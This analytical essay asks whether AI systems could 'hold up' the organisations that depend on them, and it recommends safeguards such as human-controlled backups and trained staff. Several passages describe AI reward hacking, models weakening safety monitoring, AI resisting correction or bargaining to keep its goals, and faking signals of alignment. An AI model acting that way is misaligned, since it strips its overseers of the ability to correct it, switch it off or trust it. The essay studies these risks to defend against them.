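An AI system could hold up its users only if it had interests, could withhold work, could make a credible threat, and knew what unrecoverable investments its users had made.

A system can have interests, in the sense that matters for bargaining, without having feelings. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that any gap between the goal people give a system and what they want puts the system in conflict with them. Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system circled, collecting points, and never finished the race.

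Evidence for interests of this limited kind is strong. But hold-up also requires an aim that outlasts a single task and that users could satisfy with concessions, such as wider permissions or a promise not to replace the system, and the evidence for that is much weaker. AI companies have reported models acting against their operators' wishes. According to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径*, from the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), these include two at OpenAI that weakened safety monitoring in October 2026 for reasons the company had not yet established. Such incidents justify caution, but they don't show that a model wanted something from its users.

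AI systems can already withhold some work, since models refuse individual tasks and an agent that runs a process can stop running it. However, a hosted model settles an insurer's claims in thousands of separate sessions, and all of them would have to act together to stop the work entirely. The insurer could also ask its provider to restore an earlier version. If that took two days, the insurer would lose roughly $160,000, because the system produces about $82,000 of value a day. If every version from that developer had the same problem, the insurer would have to change developers, and its loss could again approach $27 million.

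A credible threat is probably the hardest condition to meet. The owner of a printing press can threaten to remove it because the press can earn money elsewhere. An AI system usually has no such outside option. If it refused to work, its operators could shut it down or retrain it, and it would achieve none of its aims. It would have less to lose if the operators were about to replace it anyway.

Even a successful threat might gain the system very little, because its operators could break their promises once it went back to work, and it could not sue them. The system would have more leverage if it controlled its own backups, or if its users could not survive even a short stoppage.

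Knowledge of sunk investment is the easiest condition to meet. An agent that can read a firm's contracts, staffing plans and emails has enough information to work out that nobody else can settle a claim. It is less clear whether current models would use that information without being told to bargain.

A system could also secretly do poor work. This might be harder to deal with than an open demand, and the remedy is better testing. It would not be hold-up, though, because a victim can't give in to a demand it doesn't know about.

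### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Hold-up theory entered AI research before any organization depended on a language model. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared a system's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior in training, to an employment contract. Both are incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, some of what people care about is hard to measure. A gap between the reward and what people want is therefore normal, and good design has to allow for it.

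Economists had already studied how to manage such gaps between people, and found that rewarding something because it is easy to measure can be worse than not rewarding it. A school that pays teachers according to test scores gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't capture. An insurer that scored its system on claims settled per hour could get fast, careless decisions.

In property-rights theory, if an employee's unobservable decisions matter most to a business, the best solution may be to sell the business to the employee, who then bears all the consequences. The AI equivalent is to reward a system for wider results as well as its narrow task. For example, a social network might also score its photo-labeling system on whether users stay, so an offensive label that drove users away would lower the system's score.

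Hold-up appears when people discover that the system's original goal was wrong and want to change it. An employee under contract can ask for payment to accept new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system powerful enough to resist the change might have to be "bought out" in a similar way. The original goal would influence which offers the system would accept, because it would compare them with what it could achieve under that goal. They therefore recommend choosing the original goal with later changes in mind. As an alternative, they mention leaving the system uncertain about its goal so that it has a reason to value correction.

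This part of the argument is presented as speculative. It also uses the term hold-up a little differently, because the leverage comes from the system's ability to resist a change, whether or not anyone has made an investment that depends on the system. Dependence would make the problem worse. An insurer could switch off a system that resisted correction if it had another way to settle claims, but otherwise it might have to put up with the system.

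Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered whether a system could signal that its goals matched people's. A well-aligned system loses little when people correct it, so willingness to ask for correction might be a sign of alignment. But a misaligned system could fake this by asking only about decisions where it already agreed with people.

Their main proposal was that AI systems would need some way to consult the rules that surround a contract, such as law and custom. Because of these rules, a person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Today's language models have learned a great deal about such rules from text, so this gap has probably narrowed, though a system that knows a rule won't necessarily follow it.

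Later work supported keeping the right to revise a system's goals. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a mathematical model in which people care about several things but the system's goal includes only some of them. If all these things compete for limited resources, a system that keeps pursuing its goal can eventually leave people far worse off. Letting people update the goal along the way can prevent this. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argued that familiar ways of managing human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly for AI systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

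### Losing influence without any demand

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could also lose control of their institutions without anyone demanding it, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

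People can lose influence to AI systems even if none of the systems is hostile. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that doesn't. Changes in the economy, culture and politics can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become irreversible even if each AI system did what its developer intended.

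Gradual disempowerment would reduce people's bargaining leverage. Employees can insist on better terms because replacing them is slow and costly, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. They lose that leverage once their employer has a good enough alternative. Gradual disempowerment is thus close to the opposite of hold-up, but it can lead to hold-up. An insurer that dismisses its claims staff no longer has to bargain with them, but it becomes more exposed to hold-up by its AI provider.

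In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a related danger, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. He considers this outcome unlikely but extreme.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that might happen. Each decision made without people leaves them less able to judge the next, until they still vote and sign documents but no longer decide anything. This is a position paper, but the decline among Polish doctors who had worked with AI lends some support to its account of how skills fade.

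#### Replies to the argument

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. In their account, society drifts toward disaster without serious opposition. But people have organized against technologies they disliked in the past, and there are signs of a similar reaction to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their community. However, people may object to a data center because of electricity bills and still let AI make more of their decisions.

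Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these dangers are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they do.

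Another common reply is that people will still own the AI systems and can use them to protect their interests. The history of monarchy suggests that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government uses it. The comparison also gives the reply some support, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both fought to keep theirs and were executed.

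It is also unclear whether good personal representatives would be enough. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. He isn't certain which is more likely, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. If cooperation gets easier as everyone becomes better advised, the problem may go away without intervention.

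### The dispute of November 2026

Handing decisions to AI became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

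Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge," even if people made worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies had been arguing against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and at a conference that month called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

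Amodei replied the same day. Castro quotes him in Newsweek as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will." He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination." He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning." In his view, they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic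 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Both want people to stay in charge, and both sell systems that take over more and more work. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further five days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

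Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said that much of the industry expects AI to take over the running of companies and governments "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports. Ball rejects that view, which he described in a lecture he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

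Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible but harder to apply inside an organization. Settling one insurance claim is a task. But if a system settles every claim for five years and nobody else still knows how, the insurer has in practice let the system set its claims policy. The important question is whether the insurer could take the work back, and neither side in the dispute explained how organizations would keep that ability.

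### What changes about the usual protections

The insurer cannot reliably estimate how likely its AI system is to withhold work for its own purposes, but the insurer can make this harder at little cost. The system should not administer its own permissions, logs or backups, or grade the tests used to decide whether to replace it. A person should be able to cut off its access without the system's help.

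Contracts offer less protection here because a notice clause binds only the provider, and the system itself could stop working properly without notice. A more useful term would require the provider to keep an earlier version of the system ready and restore it within a fixed time.

A second supplier helps only if it offers a different model, because two copies of one model share whatever training put into them. Another developer's model is a better choice, but different models often make the same mistakes, so the insurer would need to test it for the particular behavior that caused the trouble.

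Owning a model's weights gives an organization the right to decide what happens to the model, but not necessarily control over how it behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the practical ability to do so. An owner can retrain the model, shut it down or keep an old copy. But the weights are billions of numbers, and the owner can't tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. An insurer that adapts an open-weight model also inherits tendencies from the original developer's training. To have real authority, the insurer needs good tests and people who can interpret the results.

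*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For the insurer, that would mean being able to pay valid claims whatever the model does, which makes trained staff more important. They are the fallback least likely to share the model's faults, and they can notice when its decisions are getting worse. They also make it realistic to turn the system off. A manager who has the right to do so will probably leave it running if nobody is left who can judge a disputed claim.
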